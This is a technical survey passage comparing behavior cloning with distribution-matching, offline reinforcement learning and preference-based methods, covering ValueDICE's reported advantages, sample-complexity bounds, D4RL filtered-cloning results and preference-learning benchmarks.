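- **The policy always takes the recorded action.** J is then the log of an average of exponentials minus the average of the exponents. This is never negative, and it is zero when all the recorded values are equal. With two steps and values of 0 and 1, for example, it is 0.62 − 0.5 = 0.12. The minimum over ν is therefore zero.

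Because zero is greater than minus infinity, the best policy copies the expert in every recorded state. It can take any action in other states, so the BC solution is only one of many optima.

The proof assumes a discount factor of zero and treats each state separately. Li and colleagues call this a restricted case and say that extending the proof to larger discount factors is technically difficult. ValueDICE's default discount factor is 0.99, and it uses neural networks, in which a change made for one state also affects others. Li and colleagues prove a stronger result for a related method that measures the mismatch by absolute differences. With one demonstration, BC's policy is that method's unique optimum, but the formal version of the result requires the policy to act at random in every state the expert did not visit. This assumption rules out the possibility that the method generalizes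 better than BC.

In the experiments, ValueDICE with a discount factor of zero could still outperform plain BC. With that setting, the method ignores everything after the current step, so its advantage must come from something other than planning a way back to the expert's path.

### Overfitting and weight decay

The training curves explained this result by showing that BC did well early on and then got worse as training continued. One episode contains at most about 1,000 state-action pairs, and a neural network can fit these almost perfectly while behaving erratically in the states between them.

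Li and colleagues added weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the network's parameters θ:

$$L(\theta) = L_{BC}(\theta) + \lambda\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Large parameters let a network's output change sharply between neighboring inputs, so penalizing them favors smoother policies. BC performed as well as ValueDICE even with a small λ, and both nearly matched the expert when trained on one complete demonstration.

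Kostrikov and colleagues trained the ValueDICE policy itself with orthogonal regularization, which adds a penalty when a layer's weight vectors point in similar directions. When Li and colleagues removed this penalty, ValueDICE performed poorly offline. Its original advantage therefore depended on a regularizer unrelated to rewards or distribution matching.

Kostrikov and colleagues, however, say they gave BC the same regularization, so the original comparison was not simply between regularized and unregularized methods. Their BC network used the same hidden layers to predict both an average action and how much the action should vary. Li and colleagues found that this version performed very poorly because the two predictions interfered with each other. Their own BC network predicts only the action and minimizes its squared error. The original baseline therefore lost for a different reason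 than the one the weight-decay experiment isolates, but both problems were in how BC was implemented. Li and colleagues ran every method with five random seeds.

### What happens when steps are missing

In the blog version of *Rethinking ValueDice*, Li and Xu write that ValueDICE needs about 50,000 simulator steps on many tasks, compared with 3 million for GAIL. But with one complete demonstration, its training curves looked much the same with and without the simulator. It needed few interactions because it was learning almost everything from the demonstration.

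Li and colleagues then gave ValueDICE and DAC ten demonstrations, keeping only one in every 20 steps. Both methods could use the simulator. DAC still worked, but ValueDICE failed.

ValueDICE's objective helps explain why missing steps matter. It ties the value at each recorded step to the value at the next state. In a complete recording, that next state is also recorded, with a known expert action. After subsampling it usually isn't, so the method relies on value estimates that the demonstrations don't constrain, and errors in those estimates can compound. DAC limits this with a target network, a slowly updated copy of the value network that supplies the estimates for the next state. ValueDICE has no target network, and Li and colleagues believe this is the main cause, though the two methods also differ in other ways.

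Other work found ValueDICE unreliable for further reasons. *Deterministic and Discriminative Imitation (D2-Imitation)* (2021) reports that on HalfCheetah, ValueDICE is sensitive to which RL algorithm produced the demonstrating policy and can fail to learn the expert's behavior. In *SoftDICE for Imitation Learning* (2021), Sun, Mahajan and colleagues point out that ValueDICE's gradient estimates are biased when computed from small batches, because the objective takes the log of an average. Kostrikov and colleagues knew of the bias and found that it made little difference on their benchmarks. SoftDICE, the replacement that Sun and colleagues propose, recovers the expert's policy offline from one demonstration, but this is not evidence of an advantage over cloning on tasks where regularized BC can do the same.

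### Why one demonstration can be enough

Li and colleagues note that compounding error, which would be expected to prevent learning from one demonstration, need not occur if transitions are deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state. If the clone starts where a complete demonstration started and copies its first action, it reaches the demonstration's second state, where it can copy the next action. It can follow the demonstration to the end this way without meeting a new state.

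Only the starting state can then be unfamiliar. Write |S| for the number of possible states, H for the number of steps in an episode, and m for the number of complete expert episodes in the data. Each step is worth a reward between 0 and 1. Suppose a particular state is the starting state with probability p. The chance that no demonstration starts there, but the test episode does, is

$$p(1-p)^m \le \frac{1}{em}$$

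where e is 2.718. Adding this up over all states gives at most |S|/(em), and an unfamiliar start costs at most the whole episode, H. The expected loss is therefore below

$$\frac{|S|\,H}{m}$$

which is the form of the bound that Li and colleagues give for deterministic transitions.

With random transitions, the clone can reach an unfamiliar state at any step, even if it has made no mistakes. The same calculation then applies to each of the H steps, and a clone that reaches an unfamiliar state can lose all the remaining reward. Adding up these losses gives a bound on the order of |S|H²/m.

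Take ten possible states and episodes of 100 steps. To guarantee an expected loss of no more than 5, the deterministic bound requires 200 demonstrations:

$$\frac{10 \times 100}{200} = 5$$

The general bound requires 20,000 demonstrations. With 200, the bound is 500, which is uninformative because an episode is worth at most 100. If every episode starts in the same state and transitions are deterministic, one complete demonstration is enough for a perfect score.

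The simulated robots are close to this situation. Their transitions are almost deterministic, and every episode starts in nearly the same posture. The theorem doesn't literally apply to them, because it depends on the number of states, and a robot's joint angles and velocities vary continuously. The clone never returns to exactly the same state, so it has to generalize to nearby ones, and small errors must not grow too quickly. Weight decay made a difference, so looking up the recorded action can't have been enough.

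Subsampled demonstrations lack most of the states that would keep the clone on its path, so this argument does not cover them.

### The worst case for any offline method

ValueDICE's reported win had seemed to contradict the worst-case theorem in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*. Li and colleagues cite a version of it for discounted rewards. For any offline method, there is a task with a deterministic expert on which, with high probability, the method falls short of the expert by at least a constant times

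$$\min\left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma},\; \frac{|S|}{(1-\gamma)^2 N}\right)$$

Here N is the number of recorded state-action pairs, drawn independently from the expert's behavior. The quantity 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99, replaces the episode length H. BC's worst-case loss matches this limit up to logarithmic factors.

In the tasks used to prove the bound, the right action moves the agent to a new random state, and a wrong one sends it to a dead end where it never earns reward again. The recordings don't show which action is right in states they don't include, so every method has to guess there, and changing the objective doesn't improve the guess.

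The bound compares each method's results on the task that is worst for that method, so it doesn't show that BC is the best choice for every task. Prior knowledge can help an offline method when it fits the task, but no single preference helps on every task. For example, a method with a built-in preference for left doors would beat a clone that guesses if the left door were correct in every room that the recordings omit, but would lose to it in a building where the right door is always correct.

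Li and colleagues make this distinction themselves, then suggest that BC is nonetheless optimal offline for the MuJoCo robots because they resemble the cliff tasks, in that one wrong action can end in a fall and no more reward. The resemblance is only partial, because the cliff tasks are hard when each step leads to a random new state, and Li and colleagues explain BC's success on the robots by the near absence of such randomness. So the experiments are better evidence about the robots than the lower bound is.

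The bound also applies only to methods that cannot interact with the environment. Li and Xu note that with a simulator, distribution matching can learn from fewer demonstrations than BC, and in some ideal cases the number it needs does not grow with episode length. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* compares the guarantees for the two approaches when the expert is deterministic. Under these guarantees, halving the permitted loss doubles the number of demonstrations BC needs and quadruples the number the paper's adversarial method needs. But BC's requirement increases with the complexity of the possible policies, while the adversarial method's increases with the complexity of the possible rewards. The paper recommends BC when the expert's policy is simple and the environment is complex and highly random.

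### Episode length and the log loss

Deterministic transitions are not the only way to avoid the quadratic growth. Foster and colleagues allow any transitions and instead consider what kind of policy the clone can learn. They analyze BC with its ordinary log-probability loss. If the expert is deterministic and belongs to the set of policies Π from which BC chooses, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

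$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

J is a policy's expected return, π* is the expert, and π̂ is the clone. R is the largest possible return in an episode, |Π| is the number of candidate policies, and n is the number of expert episodes.

Suppose there are a million candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations, and a permitted failure probability of 5%. The logarithm is about 17.5. If each of 100 steps can earn a reward of up to 1, R is 100 and the loss is at most 14. Doubling the episode to 200 steps doubles the bound to 28, which is still 14% of the possible return. The bound grows linearly with H when every step can earn reward, but does not depend on H if the whole episode is worth at most 1.

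This result requires parameter sharing, meaning that the same parameters choose the actions at every step, as in almost all practical networks. If the clone has to learn a separate rule for each step, with a million options each time, then log |Π| grows in proportion to H. When R also grows with H, the product of the two is again quadratic in H.

The proof counts mistakes by the episode, whereas the classical argument starts with an error rate per step and allows for the first error at any of the H steps. Foster and colleagues start with the probability that the clone and the expert disagree at least once in an episode. The two visit the same states until they first disagree, so this probability is the same whichever of them is in control, and the clone's drift into new states doesn't increase it. If they agree throughout 97% of episodes, the clone can lose at most 3% of R. Minimizing the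 log loss directly keeps the probability of disagreement small.

If the expert acts partly at random, the number of demonstrations needed grows in the worst case with the square of H, even with parameter sharing. The result for deterministic experts applies better to RL policies than to people, who may do the same thing differently each time.

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on Walker2D and on the Atari game BeamRider. They varied the episode length from 50 to 500 steps, rescaled the rewards so that the expert's average return stayed the same, and trained clones on different numbers of demonstrations. On Walker2D the loss was largely independent of episode length. On BeamRider it fell slightly as episodes got longer, possibly because longer episodes contain more state-action pairs.

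They also trained a small language model to complete sequences of nested brackets, and in that task the loss did increase with length. Longer sequences require a more complicated expert, so log |Π| also grows. This fits the theory, but it shows that "independent of episode length" holds only if the task doesn't get harder with length.

Foster and colleagues compare BC with methods that query the expert, such as DAgger. In general, these methods cannot improve on BC's guarantee when parameters are shared and the expert is in the policy class. The paper explicitly treats IRL separately, because an IRL method may know the transitions or train in a simulator, so its results do not show that BC is as good as learning a reward.

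### When no candidate policy matches the expert

The guarantee also assumes that some candidate policy matches the expert exactly. Foster and colleagues ensured this in their experiments by giving the clone the same network architecture as the expert. The standard benchmark protocol nearly meets this assumption, since its experts are usually neural networks that read the same state variables as the clone. But a human driver may react to something the car's sensors cannot detect, and then no amount of data will let the clone choose the right action every time.

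Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, divide problems according to this assumption and how much of the state space the expert covers. Let e be the error rate per step that remains however much data the clone has, and suppose that one wrong action costs at most one step's reward if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The bounds are then:

| Situation | Bound on BC's loss | With e = 0.01, H = 100, C = 5 |
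|---|---|---|
| Easy: a candidate policy matches the expert | 0 with unlimited data | 0 |
| "Goldilocks": no match, but the expert sometimes visits every state | C × e × H | 5 |
| Hard: no match, and the expert never visits some states | e × H² | 100 |

C limits how much more often the clone visits any state than the expert does. In the middle case, a method with a simulator can reduce the bound to e × H, or 1 in the example, without asking the expert for more labels. Spencer and colleagues propose doing this by giving more weight to demonstrations that resemble the states the clone reaches. Their method doesn't need a learned reward.

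Their example of a self-reinforcing error is a car that receives its previous action as an input. Human drivers who are braking usually continue to brake, so repeating the previous action predicts the next one almost perfectly. If the clone brakes once by mistake, the same rule makes it keep braking. The clone can therefore have a tiny error on held-out recordings and still fail on the road.

Spencer and colleagues argue that the popular benchmarks are in the easy category. With 25 demonstrations and seven random seeds, BC scored close to the expert on most of them:

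| Task | Expert's return | BC's return |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,554 | 3,258 |
| Walker2D | 5,496 | 5,349 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,487 | 4,605 |
| Ant | 4,186 | 3,353 |

BC fell much further behind on HalfCheetah in Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank's experiments, where GAIL's return was over 11,000, more than twice that of Spencer and colleagues' expert. That slower expert may have been easier to copy, in which case BC's score on a task depends heavily on which expert provided the demonstrations. The Ant scores also varied widely between runs.

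Spencer and colleagues often got reasonable results with BC where earlier papers reported that it did badly, by optimizing it more carefully and changing the type of network. They call for benchmarks on which the learner cannot represent the expert exactly, and want new methods compared with well-tuned BC and DAgger instead of a random policy and the expert. Li and colleagues ask for random transitions and more varied starting states, so that a method cannot succeed by replaying one demonstration.

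Foster and colleagues acknowledge that their result is less robust here. If the best available policy still errs at a rate e per step, BC trained only to minimize the number of mistakes can lose reward on the order of R × H × e, which is quadratic in H when every step earns reward. They get a bound without the extra factor of H only under a stricter measure of how closely the best available policy matches the expert over whole episodes.

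### Continuous actions

Robot torques raise another problem, because two continuous actions are almost never exactly equal. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows why this matters for the log-loss result. When a learner estimates a smooth function from n exact samples, its error can shrink in proportion to 1/n, yet it may still miss the exact value at practically every new point. The measure that the proof requires counts every miss as a disagreement with the expert, however small, so the guarantee becomes useless. Foster and colleagues' Walker2D clones did well anyway, so the theory's failure to cover this case is not evidence that BC must fail there.

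Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that small errors can grow exponentially. They construct tasks with a smooth, deterministic expert in which disturbances die out by themselves, both when nobody acts and when the expert is in control. For any offline method that returns a similarly smooth and simple policy, there is a task in this family on which its loss is at least a constant times

$$\min\left(1.05^H \varepsilon,\; \frac{1}{ML^2}\right)$$

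ε is the error a good learner can achieve on the expert's own states, and L and M limit how steeply and how sharply the clone's actions can change from state to state. The factor 1.05^H is about 130 when H is 100 steps and 17,000 when H is 200.

The proof uses two environments, each with its own expert. Each expert keeps its own environment stable but would destabilize the other, and the recordings aren't enough to determine which environment the learner is in. Doing nothing would be safe in both but would imitate the expert poorly. A policy that imitates well on the recorded states therefore fails in at least one of them.

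The result also covers IRL and offline reinforcement learning, so fitting a reward to the same demonstrations does not solve the problem. Knowing the environment's dynamics would solve it, and better data can too. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that even simple BC avoids severe compounding of errors if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path.

More flexible policies can also help. In a simulation of one of the hard tasks, a standard clone's error grew steadily over the run. A diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise from a random guess, did better, and committing to four or eight actions at a time improved it further. Random actions caused larger errors at first but ended with smaller ones than any learned policy, because the environment kept correcting them.

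## Cloning only the best data in offline benchmarks

The demonstrations in the comparisons so far came from an expert. Offline reinforcement learning datasets often mix good and bad episodes, but they also record rewards, which can be used to identify the good ones. On the most widely used offline benchmark, behavior cloning (BC) on only the good episodes scored about as well as several far more complicated methods.

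### The D4RL datasets

Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *D4RL*, paired simulators with fixed datasets, typically of about a million steps. For HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2D, the datasets differ in the policy that produced them:

| Dataset | Source of the recordings |
|---|---|
| Random | A policy with random initial parameters |
| Medium | A policy whose RL training stopped early |
| Medium-replay | Everything the learner did in training until it reached the medium level |
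| Medium-expert | Equal amounts of expert data and worse data |

Other datasets test whether a method can combine pieces of different recordings. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot is rewarded only for reaching a goal in a maze, while many of the recordings run between other points. In Franka Kitchen, people demonstrated a robot arm operating a microwave, a kettle, a light and cabinets. The whole task is shown in every recording in the *complete* set, only some in the *partial* set, and none in the *mixed* set.

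D4RL scales returns as Ho and Ermon did, with random actions at 0, but sets the expert at 100 instead of 1. Scores can exceed 100. The expert for the three robots is an RL agent, while for AntMaze and the kitchen, 100 is an estimate of the highest possible result. *Minari* (2026), a public library of RL datasets, hosts 31 D4RL datasets.

### The top tenth

Suppose a dataset has 100 trajectories, of which 10 return 100 and 90 return 20. The two kinds separate at the first step and never meet again. A clone that reproduces the mixture in the data takes the good route one time in ten, so its average return is

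$$0.1 \times 100 + 0.9 \times 20 = 28$$

Suppose a dataset has 10 good trajectories that each score 100 and 90 bad ones that each score 20. A clone of the top tenth gets 100. Cloning the top quarter keeps the 10 good trajectories and 15 bad ones, which gives 52. A clone that reproduces the full mix averages 28, and some clones of the full dataset do even worse. One that always takes the most common action gets 20. One that minimizes squared error predicts the average action, so if the good torque is +1 and the bad one is −1, it outputs −0.8, a torque no demonstrator used.

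In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) used this kind of filtering to examine their own method, a network like those behind language models. It predicts the next action from recent states, recent actions and the return it should still achieve. At test time, the user asks for a high return. To find out whether this amounts to imitating the better part of the data, they sorted the recorded steps by the return of their episode and cloned the top 10, 25, 40 or 100%. They call this percentile BC.

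They also compared both with Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), a leading offline RL method. CQL estimates how much reward will follow each action and keeps these estimates low, so that the policy doesn't favor actions whose results aren't in the data. The table shows scores averaged over the three robots and a version of Reacher.

| Method | Medium | Medium-replay | All eight datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
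| BC, top 10% | 59.7 | 53.7 | 56.7 |
| BC, top 25% | 59.5 | 45.9 | 52.7 |
| BC, top 40% | 61.4 | 37.5 | 49.4 |
| BC, all data | 60.7 | 18.6 | 39.6 |
| Decision Transformer | 58.9 | 51.0 | 54.9 |
| CQL | 51.9 | 35.1 | 43.5 |

(The paper prints 56.1 as Decision Transformer's overall average, but its eight scores average 54.9.)

Cloning only the top tenth of episodes made no difference on the medium data, where a single policy produced every episode. On medium-replay, which includes poor episodes from early in training, it scored nearly three times as high as cloning everything.

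Chen and colleagues say that the best fraction can only be found by running the clones in the simulator, so they present percentile BC as a diagnostic and not a realistic method. But choosing the best fraction this way separately for each dataset would raise the average only from 56.7 to 57.9.

Filtering also needs plenty of data. In tests on four Atari games with 500,000 recorded steps, cloning the top tenth of the data scored 2.5 on Pong, compared with 85.2 for cloning all of it and 106.1 for Decision Transformer.

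### A fairer score for CQL

CQL's low scores in that table are misleading. Chen and colleagues copied the ones for the three robots from the original CQL paper. Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021) point out in *RvS* that these scores come from an earlier version of the datasets, and that the later version fixed several problems. When they ran CQL on the later version, its score rose from 48.6 to 97.8 on Hopper medium-replay and from 26.7 to 86.1 on Walker2D medium-replay.

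Emmons and colleagues also tuned plain BC and filtered BC as carefully as their own method, RvS. Like Decision Transformer, RvS learns which actions led to which outcomes, but it uses an ordinary network with two hidden layers. One version receives a target reward, and another receives a goal state. On the robot tasks, filtered BC always cloned the top 10% of trajectories.

| Data for the three robots | BC | Filtered BC | RvS, reward target | Decision Transformer | CQL |
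|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.9 | 2.6 | 3.8 | 3.9 | 10.1 |
| Medium-replay | 26.9 | 59.7 | 57.4 | 62.0 | 77.1 |
| Medium | 56.9 | 58.1 | 57.8 | 61.4 | 65.5 |
| Medium-expert | 71.7 | 104.3 | 100.0 | 100.8 | 99.1 |
| Average | 39.6 | 56.2 | 54.7 | 57.0 | 63.0 |

Filtered BC does about as well as the two methods that are given a target return, but CQL is seven points ahead overall. Filtered BC wins only on the medium-expert data, where about half of the steps come from an expert. The top tenth of that data should be almost entirely expert data, so filtered BC is ordinary imitation of an expert there. The random data contains nothing worth copying, and CQL does at least a little better on it.

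One experiment suggests why RvS and filtering score alike. Emmons and colleagues trained RvS on Walker2D medium-expert data and tested it with a range of target returns. The policy behaved like either the medium policy or the expert, with nothing in between. Raising the target from 100 to 110 raised the score from about 70 to about 105. In effect, the policy was imitating a subset of the recordings, and the target return had to be tuned, just as filtering requires tuning the fraction of data to keep.

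### When no recording is good

Filtering whole episodes cannot produce anything better than the best episode. Fu and colleagues illustrate the alternative, stitching, with a dataset that contains paths from A to B and from B to C but none from A to C. An agent can still get from A to C by joining the two paths.

Suppose a dataset has 100 episodes, and all of them pass through the same doorway halfway along. In 50 episodes, the agent earns 40 before the doorway and nothing after it. In the other 50, it earns nothing before the doorway and 60 after it. The best episode returns 60, but an agent that acts like the first group up to the doorway and like the second group afterwards gets 100.

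Cloning everything gives an average of 50, and cloning the better half gives 60. Value learning, the approach behind CQL, works backward from the end:

1. At the doorway, one action leads to 60 and the other to 0, so being at the doorway is worth 60.
2. At the start, one action earns 40 and then reaches the doorway, for a total of 100. The other earns nothing first, for a total of 60.
3. The policy therefore takes the first group's action at the start and the second group's at the doorway.

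The argument holds only if the two groups meet in the same state, or in states similar enough for a network to treat them alike. The value estimates must also be accurate, because an overestimate at the doorway would spread back to the start.

The kitchen results fit this logic closely. On the partial set, where some recordings show the full task, filtering raised BC's score from 38.0 to 66.0. On the mixed set, where none do, filtering lowered it from 51.5 to 40.0. On the complete set, the score fell from 65.0 to 4.0, probably because the dataset was small and filtering discarded nine-tenths of it, even though every recording was good.

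In practice, however, value learning did not benefit from this. CQL's published score on the mixed set is 51.0, about the same as plain BC, and Emmons and colleagues got only 24.2 when they ran it. Their goal-directed version of RvS scored highest, at 60.3, but it receives a state in which all the subtasks are done, which gives it extra information about the task.

AntMaze is a less clean test of stitching than its design suggests, because its datasets include trajectories that reach the goal, and filtered BC clones these. On the four medium and large maze datasets, filtered BC scored between 28 and 42, while plain BC scored zero. Over all six datasets, filtered BC averaged 41.4. CQL averaged 50.6 in the published results but 11.4 in the rerun, so whether value learning beat filtering depends on which CQL implementation is used for the comparison.

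### Filtering as a weighted loss

It would be wrong to conclude from these scores that imitation can do without rewards. Filtered BC receives the return of every episode. Write the cloning loss with a weight w for each recorded step:

$$L_w(\theta) = -\sum_i w_i \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

Plain BC sets every weight to 1. Filtered BC sets it to 1 if the episode's return is above a threshold and to 0 otherwise. Advantage-weighted regression uses a smooth weight instead:

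$$w_i = e^{A_i/\lambda}$$

The advantage A is how much better the action turned out, or is expected to turn out, than the average action in that state. The number λ controls how selective the weighting is. *Implicit Offline Reinforcement Learning via Supervised Learning* (2022) groups these methods as BC that is conditioned on, filtered by or weighted by the return.

The exponential has a theoretical basis. Suppose a policy should maximize reward minus a penalty, which is λ times a standard measure of how far the policy departs from the behavior in the data. As Srinivasan and Knottenbelt (2025) recount in *Behavior Preference Regression for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, the best policy is then the policy that produced the data, multiplied by an exponential of this form and rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Offline RL with such a penalty is therefore, in theory, a weighted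 kind of cloning.

Applied to the 100 trajectories above, with each trajectory weighted by its return, the smooth version covers the whole range between cloning everything and filtering:

| Weighting | Share of weight on the 10 good trajectories | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| All equal | 10% | 28 |
| λ = 80 | 23% | 39 |
| λ = 20 | 86% | 89 |
| Top tenth only | 100% | 100 |

Weighting single steps can also produce some stitching. In the doorway example, the average value of the doorway is 30, because half of the recordings earn 60 afterwards and half earn nothing. The two actions at the start are therefore worth 70 and 30, with advantages of +20 and −20. At the doorway, the advantages are +30 and −30. With λ = 10, the weighted clone takes the better action 98% of the time at the start and almost always at the doorway, and earns about 99 on average.

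This works only because the value of the doorway is an average over both groups. If each step's weight came from what its own episode went on to earn, the start that earns 40 would look worse than the start that earns nothing, because episodes with the first start end with 40 and those with the second end with 60. The choice between judging an episode by its outcome and estimating the value of each state it passed through therefore matters more than the choice between smooth and all-or-nothing weights.

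### What a reward model could add

Filtering doesn't require a learned reward when returns are known. Otherwise, someone has to judge the recordings, and could in principle sort them directly. A reward model is then useful for extending a few judgments to many recordings, dividing credit within an episode, and scoring behavior that nobody recorded.

Pairwise comparisons make the first of these more valuable than it may seem. Suppose we draw random pairs from the same 100 trajectories and clone whichever trajectory a perfect judge prefers in each pair. Most pairs contain two bad trajectories, and the judge still has to prefer one, so a good trajectory wins in only 19% of the pairs. The clone therefore averages about 35, barely better than the 28 from cloning everything. A model that learned from the same comparisons to score every trajectory could pick out the ten good ones.

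Dividing credit between the parts of an episode is harder. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) notes that preferences between trajectories identify rewards only through differences in return. In the doorway example, a judge who compares whole episodes prefers the second group, whose return is higher by 20. A reward of −20 for the first group's start and 0 for everything else fits those comparisons as well as the true reward does, but a policy trained on it would avoid the first group's start, which is the better one. Comparing the halves of the episodes separately would rule out this reward.

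Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) argue in *PAWS* that most preference-based methods have this problem because they fit scores to whole segments of behavior and then use them to judge single steps. PAWS learns an advantage function from preferences, but it sums the advantages over each segment and gives every step in the segment the same exponential weight. The policy update is again weighted BC. PAWS sets λ from the number of segments that should effectively count, without trying out policies in the simulator. Taranovic and colleagues report that PAWS consistently outperformed existing preference-based methods on simulated manipulation and locomotion. If so, a learned score can be more useful for selecting what to imitate than as a step-by-step reward for RL.

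### Cloning what a judge prefers

The simplest way to use preferences is to clone the preferred segments without using scores. In *Contrastive Preference Learning*, Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) tested this baseline on six robot-arm tasks from the MetaWorld benchmark. They trained policies to about 50% success, recorded 2,500 episodes from each, and drew segments of 64 steps. They then compared segments automatically, preferring the one whose actions were closer in quality to those of a fully successful policy.

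The cloning baseline trained on all the segments first and then on the preferred ones. A second baseline, P-IQL, fitted a reward model to the comparisons and ran offline RL on it. The new method, CPL, has no reward model either. It gives each segment a score S, the discounted sum of α log π(a | s) over its steps, where α is a constant, and minimizes

$$-\log \frac{e^{S^+}}{e^{S^+} + e^{\lambda S^-}}$$

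Here S⁺ belongs to the preferred segment and S⁻ to the rejected one, and λ is between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the policy makes the preferred actions more probable than the rejected ones. If λ were 0, the rejected segment would have no effect and training would only make the preferred actions more probable, as cloning does.

With the simulator's state as input and one comparison for every two segments, CPL beat the cloning baseline and P-IQL on five of the six tasks. Switching the input to camera images helped cloning moderately and P-IQL substantially. With images and the same sparse comparisons, CPL and P-IQL did about equally well on most tasks. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the random image shifts used in training improved P-IQL's value estimates. CPL also consistently beat percentile BC that selected episodes by the true reward.

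Cloning only the preferred segments therefore performed worse than it could have because it ignored the information in the rejected segments, which CPL used without fitting a reward. The conditions somewhat favored CPL, because the judge followed the preference model that CPL assumes. Hejna and colleagues argue that P-IQL should benefit from such labels too, since a reward learned from them already indicates the best action at each step.

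The CPL paper also tests its method on D4RL with 100 or 500 comparisons by real people. That is too few to sort a whole dataset, so the researchers first trained a model to predict which of two complete segments a person would prefer, then used it to label the rest. The table also includes filtered BC from Emmons and colleagues. Preference Transformer learns its reward with a transformer before running offline RL.

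| Dataset | P-IQL | Preference Transformer | CPL | Filtered BC, true returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2D medium-expert | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 | 109.0 |
| Walker2D medium-replay | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 | 62.5 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 | 110.9 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 | 75.9 |

No method leads on every dataset. Filtered BC has the highest average, about 90, compared with 88 for Preference Transformer. But filtered BC had access to the true return of every episode, while the other methods had at most a few hundred human judgments, so learning from preferences did rather well given the information available to it.

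Later preference studies keep some form of cloning as a baseline. In *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025) clone all the preferred segments and compare the result with P-IQL, CPL and their own method. They warn that when policies of different quality produced the data, a learner can attribute a weak policy's poor result to randomness in the environment. Their method therefore records which policy produced each segment, and they report significant improvements. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), plain BC and P-IQL both failed to open a drawer, barely reaching the handle. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) adds successful recordings to a BC baseline to separate the benefit of more data from that of preferences.

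### The case for offline reinforcement learning

Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022) argue in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* that offline RL should outperform BC when rewards are sparse or the data are noisy, especially on long tasks. They describe environments where offline RL can do better even if all the data come from an expert, and show that a policy it trains on sufficiently noisy, suboptimal data can outperform one cloned from expert data. In experiments on small diagnostic tasks, robot manipulation, mazes and Atari games, with data of varying quality, modern offline RL significantly outperformed BC under the conditions they identified.

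Noisy demonstrations are harder to filter when episodes are long. If a demonstrator makes a random mistake on 10% of steps, 35% of 10-step recordings contain no mistake, and a filter can keep those. At 100 steps, only about one recording in 38,000 is free of mistakes. Value learning doesn't need a flawless recording, because it can learn from one episode that an action at step 12 was bad and from another that an action at step 80 was. A clone that always takes the most probable action would also avoid purely random mistakes, so value learning's advantage is largest when mistakes are common or systematic.

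Value learning is also preferable when rewards depend on chance. A dataset might contain 100 recordings of a gamble that yields a reward of 100 one time in ten and otherwise nothing, and 100 recordings of a safe action that always yields 20. The ten best recordings would all be lucky gambles. A policy cloned from them would gamble every time and average 10, half the safe action's reward. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) criticizes methods that condition on the return for this flaw, and notes that earlier offline RL studies mostly used deterministic or nearly deterministic environments. Results on D4RL's robot tasks would therefore not have exposed the problem.

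The evidence on sparse rewards is less favorable to Kumar and colleagues. Chen and colleagues tested a game in which the agent must pick up a key, cross an empty room and open a door, with a reward only at the end. When the training data was 1,000 episodes of random actions, a policy cloned from the successful episodes solved the game 70% of the time, compared with 13% for CQL. When they moved all of Hopper's reward to the last step of each episode, CQL's score on medium-expert data fell from 111.0 to 9.0. Percentile BC scored 102.6 with both the original and the delayed rewards, because it uses only each episode's total reward.

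CQL evidently has trouble carrying a late reward back over many steps, which value learning is supposed to do well. Kumar and colleagues' conditions are better read as describing where the data contain information that filtering cannot extract. A particular algorithm may still fail to extract it, as the two very different CQL scores on AntMaze also suggest.

### Filtered cloning beside recent methods

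Newer papers often leave out filtered BC. Srinivasan and Knottenbelt (2025) report state-of-the-art results on D4RL's robot and AntMaze tasks, but their baselines are other offline RL and preference-based methods. In *Sample-Efficient Policy Constraint Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning based on Sample Filtering*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) keep the episodes with above-average reward and run three offline RL algorithms on them. The algorithms performed better with filtering than without it. Chen, Liu and colleagues argue that BC is unsuitable for mixed data and generalizes less well, but this is an argument against cloning the whole dataset. The obvious comparison would be BC trained on the same filtered episodes.

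*Diffusion Classifier-Driven Reward for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained CQL on the true reward and on several rewards learned from preferences. The table gives a rough cross-study comparison of three of its results with the BC scores from Emmons and colleagues, averaged over HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2D.

| Method | Medium | Medium-replay | Medium-expert | Average |
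|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 56.9 | 26.9 | 71.7 | 51.9 |
| CQL, simple reward model | 59.8 | 24.2 | 73.2 | 52.4 |
| Filtered BC, true returns | 58.1 | 59.7 | 104.3 | 74.0 |
| CQL, diffusion-based reward model | 64.9 | 64.4 | 103.6 | 77.6 |
| CQL, true reward | 62.3 | 71.1 | 101.5 | 78.3 |

The quality of the learned reward clearly mattered. With the simple reward model, CQL did about as well as a clone that ignores rewards, although a near-zero score on Hopper medium-replay accounts for part of this. With the better model, CQL almost matched CQL on the true reward and slightly exceeded filtered BC while using less information. Filtered BC scored only about four points below CQL on the true reward, which is a small gap for a comparison across two studies.

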